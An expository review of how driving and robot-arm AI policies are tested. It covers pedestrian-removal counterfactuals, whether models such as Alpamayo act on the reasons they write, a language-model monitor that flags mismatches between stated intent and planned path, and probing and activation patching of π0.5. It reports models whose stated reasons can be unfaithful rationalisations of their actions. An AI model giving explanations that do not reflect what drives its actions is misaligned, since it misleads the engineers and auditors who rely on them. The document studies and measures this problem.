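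Suppose a car is moving at 4 metres a second and a pedestrian stands 9 metres ahead. With the pedestrian removed, the policy plans to continue at the same speed, which would take the car through the spot where the pedestrian stands. With the pedestrian visible, it plans to brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop after 4 metres. At night it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The formulas give $F = 2.1$, $I = 0.5$ and $\Delta S = 2.0$ metres, so this is avoidance. One of the paper's illustrations similarly shows DiffusionDrive stopping short of a pedestrian whom its other plan would have reached.

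If the first two plans were swapped, so that the car drove on only when the pedestrian was in view, $F$ would still be 2.1 but $\Delta S$ would be $-2.0$. In another illustration, DiffusionDriveV2 does plan to go further with the pedestrian in view than without.

### What the six policies did

The main results cover six policies on 246 Singapore scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark, for a total of 1,476 cases. Only 35 showed genuine avoidance. This low count makes the policies look worse than they are, because the recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes and a plan to stay put was usually correct.

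The researchers therefore ran the scenes again with the policies' speed input set to 4 or 8 metres a second. Across all the speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position in 787 cases. Only 15 of these (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. The two added speeds had no night plans, so most of the 787 cases faced an easier test than the full one. For every policy, the median increase in clearance when the pedestrian was present was 3 centimetres or less.

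For all six policies, changing the lighting affected the plan more on average than removing the pedestrian did. The table gives this and two other results, measured on a second set of frames from the nuScenes dataset. A collision here means that the planned path meets the pedestrian's recorded path, so a plan made with the pedestrian removed from the image can still count as a collision.

| Policy | Planned distance (human driver = 1) | Pedestrian effect ÷ lighting effect | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
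|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to the collision rate. Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that collisions depended mainly on how far each policy planned to drive, and that DiffusionDrive looked safe because its plans covered half the distance the human drove. An update that lengthened its plans could remove that apparent safety. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because DiffusionDriveV2 planned much longer paths than DiffusionDrive and collided less, and AutoVLA collided almost three times as often as Alpamayo-1.5 over a similar distance.

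Ordinary benchmark scores would not have shown any of this. Removing the pedestrian changed the policies' error against the human driver's path by at most 7 centimetres. The policies' ranking on all 783 Singapore scenes was also unrelated to their ranking on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

To test whether results from one city apply in another, the researchers wrote down seven predictions based on 88 frames from Boston and checked them on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four predictions held for the five policies that met the test's conditions. Lighting again affected every policy's plan more than the pedestrian did, SimLingo again collided most, and the policies ranked in roughly the same order by planned distance. They also ranked in roughly the same order by how much their plans changed when a pedestrian who required no reaction was removed, but this last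 result is weak evidence because five policies in random order would pass that test about 9% of the time.

The exact values did not transfer well from Boston to Singapore, where only 60% of the measurements fell inside the Boston confidence intervals. The prediction that seeing the pedestrian would bring almost no safety benefit also failed, because the upper confidence limits for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were too high to rule out a modest benefit. The lighting result needed at most 14 frames per policy, but showing that a policy reacts to danger at all could take from 57 to more than 1,300 frames.

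### How far to trust the 1.9%

The added speeds are probably the biggest weakness. Most of the 787 cases combine an image recorded by a slow or stationary car with a speed that the car never had. AutoVLA also uses several consecutive frames, which may show that the car is stationary while the speed input is 8 metres a second. A policy could respond oddly to these mismatched inputs and still behave well on the road. At the recorded speeds, 1 of 53 cases showed avoidance, which is also 1.9%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Even 10% would be very low for cases in which the car is about to pass within a metre of someone.

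The image edits are a smaller concern. Where the detector could still find the pedestrian after removal, the policy might have seen them too, which would make $F$ too small. Traces of the editing would make $F$ too large. The researchers estimated this error at 5 to 17% of the effect by pasting similar patches onto empty road. When they kept only the edits that passed the detector's check, the ratio of pedestrian effect to lighting effect rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1.

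The lighting comparison depends on how strong the edit was. The edit darkened a mid-grey pixel to about a tenth of full brightness and changed the whole image, while the pedestrian filled a small part of it. A milder edit would have given a smaller $I$. Careful drivers slow down at night, so some response to darkness would be reasonable. However, DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster in the dark, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian.

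Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, found a similar imbalance with different edits. They removed the car ahead or inserted a pedestrian in some images, turned others to night or rain, and measured the change in the output of several image encoders, which turn an image into the numbers that a planner works from. The output of three standard encoders changed two to five times as much with the lighting and weather as with the road users. This is partly expected, because night and rain alter every part of an image. But an encoder they had trained specifically for planning changed 1.4 times as much with the road users as with the lighting and weather, so the imbalance does not seem inevitable. They did not test whether the plans changed in the same way.

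SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, but the Check-Up tested it on real photographs. Its plans moved in more scenes than those of the other five policies combined, and more often towards the pedestrian than away (32 times against 13). Pooled figures for how often plans moved the wrong way therefore reflect SimLingo more than driving policies in general. But all six policies gained little safety from seeing the pedestrian. On a scale from −1 to 1 for that gain, they scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the human drivers' actual paths scored 0.57.

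Some planners do respond to edits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) kept a planner's route and past motion fixed and changed only the image from its single camera. Turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. These were two illustrative cases, so they don't give a rate to compare with the 1.9%. Red lights may also be easier to learn from recordings than pedestrians, since almost every driver responds to a red light the same way.

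### What closed-loop testing would add

All the Check-Up's plans are open-loop. A real car makes a new plan several times a second, and at 4 metres a second it needs only about 1.3 metres to stop if it brakes hard, so a policy that ignores a pedestrian in one plan may still react in a later one. Some of the 787 plans might therefore have ended safely. But small shifts caused by lighting could add up as the car drives. Only a closed-loop test can show which of these happens.

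*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) suggests that the difference could be large. The researchers replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. The planner also received its own speed and the road layout, but no information about current traffic. On NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan, it still got 91.1 points out of 100, compared with 93.7 with cameras.

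The deficit was much larger in closed loop. On 14 NAVSIM scenes rebuilt in the RealEngine simulator, the planner without cameras matched the normal one when each made a single plan (87.1 against 86.6), but fell behind when it had to keep driving (72.3 against 88.2). In tests with extra road users inserted, it scored 28.1 against 53.8. However, the closed-loop gap was small on a set of mostly straight routes in another simulator (32.2 against 36.4). A closed-loop test can show whether a policy reacts to pedestrians only if some pedestrians in the test require a reaction.

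Nobody has yet shown that the Check-Up's rankings would hold in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes work by a Waymo team in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures fairly regularly within one family of networks but not across different designs. The Check-Up compares different designs. Closed-loop scores have problems too. For instance, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines whether the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, still measures what its designers calibrated it for.

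### One cause found, others possible

If a clean edit removes only the pedestrian and the plan changes, the pedestrian was a cause of the original plan in that scene. This is better evidence than a heatmap because it shows what the policy did when the input changed. It supports a general claim about pedestrians only as far as the tested scenes resemble the other scenes the claim covers. A result can depend on where an object is. In Atrey's Breakout test, for example, the highlighting on a heatmap faded as the tunnel moved.

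An unchanged plan is harder to interpret. The policy may have missed the pedestrian, it may have had another sufficient reason to brake, or the pedestrian may not have required a reaction. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) helps with the last possibility by sorting the objects in a scene into three kinds. Removing an active object, such as the traffic light that the car is obeying, would change what the car should do now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, does not matter yet, but a change within half a second could make it matter. A distractor, such as a parked car well out of the way, matters neither now nor after such a change. Only removing an active object should change the car's present action, although a cautious driver might reasonably leave more room for a dormant one. Deciding which objects are active is difficult. A language model drafted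 the benchmark's causal diagrams, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them.

Finding one cause also doesn't rule out others. A scene with 20 possible cues has $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of present and absent cues, and removing them one at a time tests only 20. De Haan and colleagues found the true causes in two simple control tasks within tens of trial runs, partly by assuming that each cue contributed separately to the policy's success. That assumption fails for a car that ignores pedestrians only when the vehicle ahead is moving. Testers also have to think of a cue before they can edit it. If none of the 246 Singapore scenes contained a particular road marking, a policy could yield to the pedestrian in all of them and still drive on at a crossing with that unfamiliar marking.

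## Driving models that state their reasons

An engineer who edits scenes has to guess which object or cue to test. Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) provide a candidate by writing a short explanation, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before planning a path. If these explanations were faithful, an auditor could learn the cause of each manoeuvre from them, and an engineer investigating a failure would know where to start.

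### How Alpamayo writes and plans

Researchers in this area usually test NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes two connected networks. The first is a vision-language model that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, then writes a sentence or so of reasoning. The second, called the action expert, uses the first network's internal state to output accelerations and curvatures for the next 6.4 seconds. A simple motion model converts these into a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

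Let $x$ be the images and recent motion, $c$ the text and $a$ the path. The model draws

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x).$$

The second expression contains $x$ as well as $c$, so the path need not depend on the text. The camera features that show the pedestrian reach the action expert directly and may be enough to make the car brake. The car's recent motion may also be enough, and relying on it is a familiar shortcut in imitation learning. Because a separate network produces the path, the model can write "yield" and still plan to drive on. ORION, another VLA that researchers often test, gives its planner a compressed summary instead of the words themselves. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such text may only rationalise an action that a separate planner chose.

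NVIDIA tried to tie the text to the driving through its training data. For each clip, annotators chose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, which includes yielding, changing lanes and nudging sideways within the lane. They could cite only causes visible before the decision. This should teach the model to write specific, sensible explanations of what the human driver did, but it doesn't guarantee that the action expert uses them.

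The paper also describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between text and action, and reports that this raised agreement by 37%. Published results for the public Alpamayo-R1 model, however, probably concern a model without this training. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues) and *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both say that the released R1 had only supervised fine-tuning, and that its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, added the reinforcement learning. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) disagrees, describing the public R1 as having had the reinforcement learning.

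Manalu and colleagues say that the models differ only in this last stage of training, but Nguyen and colleagues say that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, a difference between R1 and 1.5 could come from those changes rather than from reinforcement learning. None of these studies tested Alpamayo 2 Super, a later successor that NVIDIA released in August 2026.

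### Editing the text and keeping the scene

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text a model writes affects its plan. They ran each model once, edited its text, and had it plan again from the edited text and the same images and motion. Some edits changed the decision stated in the text by having a language model rewrite it (so that "nudge left" became "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or replacing it with a sentence from another scene. Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless tokens.

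A network may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit $T$ in scene $s$,

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big),$$

where $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If negating the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the remaining 0.6 metres count as an effect of the meaning.

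To put these distances on a common scale, the researchers blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance. ORION's results come from the DriveLM dataset and the others from NVIDIA's driving recordings.

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
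|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of ordinary text mattered more than its content. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of decision. However, deleting its text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. Most of the text probably repeats information the action expert already gets from the cameras, so removing it usually has little effect, although false text can still change the path.

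The 14 to 19% is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change, so it is not the text's share of the decision. A different baseline would have given a different percentage. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path, 6.4 seconds ahead, by about 2.1 metres on average. Over the same 6.4 seconds, a car that brakes from 10 metres a second at 2 metres per second squared ends up 39 metres behind one that keeps its speed. Not every rewrite changed driving on to stopping, but an average of 2 metres suggests that the model seldom carried out the new decision in full.

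The same researchers also edited the images shown to AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, removing the object that each model's text had given as its reason. They removed between 104 and 164 objects per model. None of the new texts cited the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the scene. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. The researchers don't say how often this happened.

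### Left, right and bends in the road

An explanation should at least describe the action correctly. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's unedited text described a move to the left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

Road curvature could explain part of this. The researchers measured the end of the path relative to the car's initial heading, not to the lane. A car that follows a bend of radius $R$ for a distance $d$ ends up about $d^2/2R$ to the side. At 10 metres a second the path is 64 metres long, so even a gentle bend with a radius of a kilometre moves its end by 2 metres. A nudge within the lane is usually smaller than that, and the car may have returned to the middle of the lane by the end of the path.

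Yu and colleagues compared Alpamayo-1.5's paths with lane maps. In one case, the text described a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The lane bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but within the lane the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, matching the description.

The comparison with AutoVLA is also uneven. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended about 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns at junctions, which a bend in the road can't easily mask. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text about turning left and the turn itself, so its good score shows that the text describes the path, but not that the text influences it.

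Curvature probably doesn't explain all the contradictions, since people who judged Alpamayo-1.5's paths with the road in view still found many. But the true rate of contradiction among the 155 scenes is probably lower than the 54% estimated from the paths' endpoints. Measuring the same paths against their lanes would show how much lower.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber concluded that Alpamayo-1.5's text strongly influences its driving. They replaced the text while the model drove along an empty street in the CARLA simulator. Text mentioning a pedestrian ahead reduced the distance the model planned to cover over the next 2 seconds by 0.35 metres, and text mentioning a car reduced it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating increased it by 0.08 metres. As a control, they fed the model's own text back through the same procedure, and the plan did not change.

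These small differences add up in a closed loop. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the false text about a car, the model had covered 20 metres less than normal, about a third of the route.

This result is closer to that of Manalu and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Falling 0.35 metres short after 2 seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.18 metres per second squared. If that continued, the car would be 3.6 metres behind after 6.4 seconds, compared with the 2.1 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured for a rewritten decision. Nguyen and colleagues call the effect strong because it is large compared with its variation from step to step, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak because it is small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras. Much of the remaining difference may come from the setting. An empty street offers little visual evidence against the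 text, and Alpamayo was trained on real footage, so its vision probably works less well in a simulator. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

They also tested conflicts between the text and the cameras by placing an obstacle on the road and repeatedly inserting text that said the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a parked car every time. The text's influence seems to depend on how conspicuous the obstacle is. Faithfulness also has a drawback, because a model that acts on its text will act on the mistakes in it too. On a simulated suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers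 substituted text about accelerating, it finished every time.

Agreement between a model's stated intention and its driving can be misleading. ORION's stated intention matched its change of speed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, while Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% in one situation. Alpamayo tended to brake early and then keep producing text about slowing down when it was already moving very slowly. But ORION's planner did not respond to the text's meaning. When researchers took text that accompanied braking in one run and inserted it into another, the planned path shortened by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. Text telling ORION to accelerate made it brake. ORION's text and actions probably agree because both depend on the same images.

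Chembu and colleagues report that the text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path. When they replaced it with instructions that contradicted each other, the path stayed the same, whichever of the model's other inputs they masked. OpenREAD, another VLA, also kept to its path as long as it had images. But these results come from a single scene, chosen as representative, and an average effect of a couple of metres over hundreds of scenes is compatible with no effect in one of them. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation ($r = -0.1$) between answering causal questions correctly and planning accurate paths. This shows that good answers don't reliably indicate good driving, but a model's text could influence its path whether or not its answers are correct.

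*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 without editing the model's stated reasons. It added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images from 1,996 recorded drives and ran the model on the clean and altered versions. The planned path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the stated reasons changed, 5.3 times as far as the 4.1 metres when they stayed the same word for word.

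Each of these distances is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points of the path, so it is much larger than the typical shift at one point. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed, which is much less alarming than nearly 22, and 0.5 metres when it did not. The ratio is the same. Even the heaviest noise raised the average error against the human driver's path only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres, so many of the changed plans were presumably about as good as the originals.

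The link is also only a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. Fog that hides the car ahead can change the text and the path separately, without either influencing the other. A changed text might still be useful as a warning, since it often accompanied a changed plan. With light noise, it caught 79% of the cases in which the combined shift exceeded 5 metres (about 0.6 metres per point) and raised a false alarm in 4% of the rest. With heavy noise, it caught 63% and the false alarms rose to 27%. But a car in real fog has no clean image to compare with, so the alarm would need a substitute, such as the text from a moment earlier.

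### Consistent text can still be unfaithful

Developers increasingly train models so that their text and actions agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that this is not enough. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving but need not be faithful. For example, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo-R1's error on clean images was 2.0 metres when it wrote out its reasoning and 2.3 metres when they cut the text off after one token. The improvement may come from the content of the text, the extra computation used to write it, or both.

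Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness for a model that works in stages. The model writes a scene description $z_1$ from the observation $o$, then a justification $z_2$, then a decision $z_3$, and finally plans a path $a$. In a strictly faithful model, each stage depends only on the one before. If someone changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, because the image can affect the path only through the earlier stages. Alpamayo is not strictly faithful by this standard, since its action expert also uses the images.

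Testing this properly requires interventions, which are too expensive to run throughout training. The researchers therefore use a simpler test that checks whether five pairs of stages fit together, such as the image and the description, or the justification and the path. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if stage $v$ makes sense given stage $u$, and 0 if it does not. The whole output is consistent if

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v) = 1,$$

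so a single mismatch makes it inconsistent.

They prove that a strictly faithful model always passes. The model produces each stage from the previous one alone, so each stage must fit the one before it. When two stages are further apart, such as the justification and the path, the earlier one can influence the later one only through the stages between them, so the path must still be traceable to the justification. Every factor in the product is therefore 1.

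Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose again that the text gives the pedestrian as the reason for braking when the real cause was the brake lights ahead. Every pair fits and $F = 1$, even though the explanation is unfaithful.

Even the first half of the proof relies on the generous assumption that a stage that depends on the previous one will also be consistent with it. A model that always steered right when its text said "left" would depend completely on its text but fail the check every time. ORION's braking in response to a text about accelerating shows that something like this can happen. A failed check may therefore mean either that the text had no influence or that it affected the planner in a way no reader would expect.

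Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving brings better reasoning by comparing Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The later version often planned a more accurate path even where its text had not changed or had got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the text had also improved, which suggests some connection. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which seems fair for 200 samples split into several categories.

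They then trained a different model directly for consistency. A smaller network called Pinocchio scored the five pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded both high scores and accurate paths. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61% of the trained model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% for an otherwise similar model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57% for one rewarded for matching expert explanations. The consistency-trained model's path error was about 4% higher than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

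The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes and counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and responded suitably because of it. Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), so the 1.6-fold improvement they report rests on a difference of about two scenes. Google's Gemini model judged all these results and also produced the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so the comparison may favour Pinocchio for having learned to match Gemini's judgements. On a sample of judgements, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 87 to 95% of the time. The published results do not test whether editing the trained model's text changes its path to match, so although the training has clearly made the text more consistent, it may not have made it more faithful.

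### Checking the path against the text

The text a driving model writes can help catch mistakes even if it had no influence on the planned path. If the model writes that it will stop but plans to drive on, at least one of the two is wrong. Yu and colleagues built a monitor based on this idea and tested it on DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 texts and paths that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

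The monitor can only be as good as the text it relies on. Human annotators counted a text as reliable if it described the scene accurately, proposed a safe action and made logical sense. Of 150 texts, 50 failed, 43 of them because they described something the images did not support, such as placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Texts about keeping to the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. Yielding is the decision that matters most at a crossing, but eight cases are too few to give a useful rate.

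The path contradicted the text in 26 of the 100 cases where the text was reliable. Seven of these 26 paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). The numbers are small, but if consistency were unrelated to safety, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand samples. So a mismatch seems to be a real warning sign, even though most of the mismatched paths were harmless.

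To automate the check, the researchers had a language model score how well the text matched a summary of the path. They measured performance with the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of contradictions caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. Four different judge models scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when the summary gave only raw positions, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when it also gave the car's position within its lane. Many of the errors that the lane information removed came from bends mistaken for sideways manoeuvres, which is further reason to suspect that curvature affected the left-or-right results above.

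The best version used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It caught 21 of the 26 contradictions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent paths. It was much less precise as a warning of danger. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms were false. The other judges flagged 21 to 38 safe paths. Two simple monitors that did not use the text flagged at most 4 of the 9 unsafe paths.

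False alarms are tolerable if an alarm only saves a plan for later review, but not if it makes the car brake on a motorway. With one of the smaller judges, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88%, but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88 to 60%. Speed is another obstacle, since Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The faster of the two text-writing judges timed took nearly 4 seconds per check. A judge that outputs only a score took about a tenth of a second, but it was the one that flagged 38 safe paths.

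All these results exclude the unreliable texts, which human annotators removed beforehand. A car on the road would need an automatic way to remove them, which the researchers have not built. The monitor also can't be expected to catch an error that the text and the path share. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 were consistent with their texts. If the model fails to detect the pedestrian at the crossing, it may well write that the road is clear and plan to drive on, and the monitor would find no mismatch.

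## Reading and editing a robot policy's internal activity

If neither a driving model's text nor its path accounts for a pedestrian, its activations (the network's internal numbers) might show whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and drove on. The two faults probably need different fixes, such as more varied training images for the first and better demonstrations for the second.

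Most published experiments on activations concern robot arms. Many use π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Like Alpamayo, it pairs a vision-language network with an action expert, which here outputs the next 50 movements. The action expert has 18 layers, each of which computes 1,024 numbers per movement. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop household tasks.

### Information a probe can decode

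A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes how to fit one to π0.5. Researchers run recorded episodes through the policy and save the activation vector $h$ at each moment. They label each moment with something they already know, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup, and fit a weighted sum

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

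to predict the label. If the predictions are accurate on new episodes, the information is present in that layer, in a form that simple arithmetic can extract.

Even when a probe can decode a variable, the policy may not use it. Suppose a layer in the car at the crossing computes only two numbers, $h_1$ for how visible the pedestrian is and $h_2$ for how bright the brake lights ahead are, and the car brakes at $6h_2$. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ decodes the pedestrian's visibility perfectly, but setting $h_1$ to zero would not change the braking.

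Real policies show a similar gap. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports on more than 420,000 episodes with five VLAs and one policy that takes no language. Probes could identify the task from the activations of one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, with at least 97.7% accuracy. On tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly obvious, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes with an empty instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the same scene allows several goals, emptying the instruction cut success from 98% to 12%. The policy therefore depended on the instruction in some tasks and hardly at all in others, and the probe's accuracy could not show which. Probes also recovered the type of prompt from π0.5 with 99.3% accuracy, but when the prompt told the robot not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

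To find out what a policy uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, did this to π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 with a method called activation patching. They ran each policy once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, for example with "left" changed to "right". They then repeated the altered run with one layer's activations copied from the correct run. If $M$ is the error of the predicted movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

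$$M(\text{altered run, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered run}).$$

A large fall in the error means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

On 10,000 recorded moments, GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, but much less to synonyms or names of absent objects. The effects were concentrated in the early layers that take in language in GR00T, and in the earliest layers and a few later ones in π0.5. An engineer therefore can't assume that the same layers will matter in different models.

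Patching needs a separate run for every layer, so researchers often estimate the effects from the slope of the error, which takes only three passes through the network. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimate closely matched patching for GR00T but not for π0.5. The two can differ because the slope describes the effect of a very small change, while patching replaces the whole activation.

### Copying one task's activations into another

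Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes to diagnose a failure. A fine-tuned policy reliably puts a can of soup in a basket, but puts it on the floor when the researchers move the basket five centimetres to the left. The policy might have failed to locate the basket, or it might have learned a fixed movement to the basket's position in training.

They recorded the activations during a successful run of task A. They then started task B, in a different scene and with its own instruction, and at every step $t$ overwrote the activations with the recorded ones:

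$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}.$$

One experiment inserted activations recorded in scene A into the last two layers of π0.5's action expert while the policy ran in scene B. The reasoning was that a policy with a concept of the task would adapt to scene B, while one that replayed coordinates would follow the path from scene A. π0.5 followed A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%. Random activations of the same size favoured neither task, so the effect depended on the content of the recorded activations.

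The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e, a physical robot arm. With injected activations, the arm performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks swapped. It never did so without injection. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position, grasped once and released there, whether it had closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

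Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 runs "motor programs" tied to fixed coordinates. But injection this late in the network would give nearly the same result for any policy. The action expert starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and adds a series of corrections, which its layers compute. In the recorded run the corrections turned the noise $\epsilon_A$ into the movement $a_A$, so they added up to $a_A - \epsilon_A$. Overwriting the last two layers fixes the corrections at their recorded values, whatever the cameras show. A new run that starts from noise $\epsilon_B$ therefore ends at

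$$\epsilon_B + (a_A - \epsilon_A) = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A).$$

This expression contains nothing from scene B. On the physical arm, the researchers reused the recorded noise, which makes the last term zero, and they confirmed in simulation that this reproduces the recorded action exactly. The arm would have gone to the old position even if π0.5 had located the object perfectly from the images during the recording. Similarly, replaying a driver's steering on another street would repeat the original turns without showing that the driver had been ignoring the road.

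When given the instruction for the recorded task, the unmodified policy did reach the displaced object, so the paper's appendix attributes the fixed coordinates to the injected program. The 50 of 50 result is therefore weak evidence about how π0.5 normally finds objects.

Ordinary behaviour is better evidence for the diagnosis. Grant and colleagues cite tests by Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects in LIBERO cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that changing the object's name in the instruction had no statistically significant effect on where the arm ended up. A policy tied to its training positions would behave like this, but so might one whose vision works poorly on unfamiliar layouts.

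The injection rates for other models are hard to compare with π0.5's. SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, followed A's path in 52.1% of episodes. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the way it alternates between vision-language and action layers, but their software could replace only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA, so the intervention was also weaker. GR00T N1.5's rate was 57.0% when they compared the commanded movements, but 6.7% when they compared the velocity of the robot's hand and included near-ties.

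A smaller edit was more informative because π0.5 still had to compute the movement. When the researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, success at the chosen task fell to 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single direction, computed from the average difference between the true instruction and the filler, to the activations in an early layer of the vision-language network. Success rose to 113 of 150, compared with 139 for the true instruction and 6 for a random direction. This is good evidence that π0.5 uses that direction to select a goal. Repeating the test with the objects moved would help show whether the goal is an object or a stored position.

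### Splitting activations into features

Probes find only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for recurring patterns without labels. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of fixed directions $u_i$, called features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, u_i.$$

Training keeps the sum close to the original and lets only a few of the strengths $f_i(h)$ be nonzero. Grant and colleagues turn π0.5's 1,024 numbers into as many as 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time.

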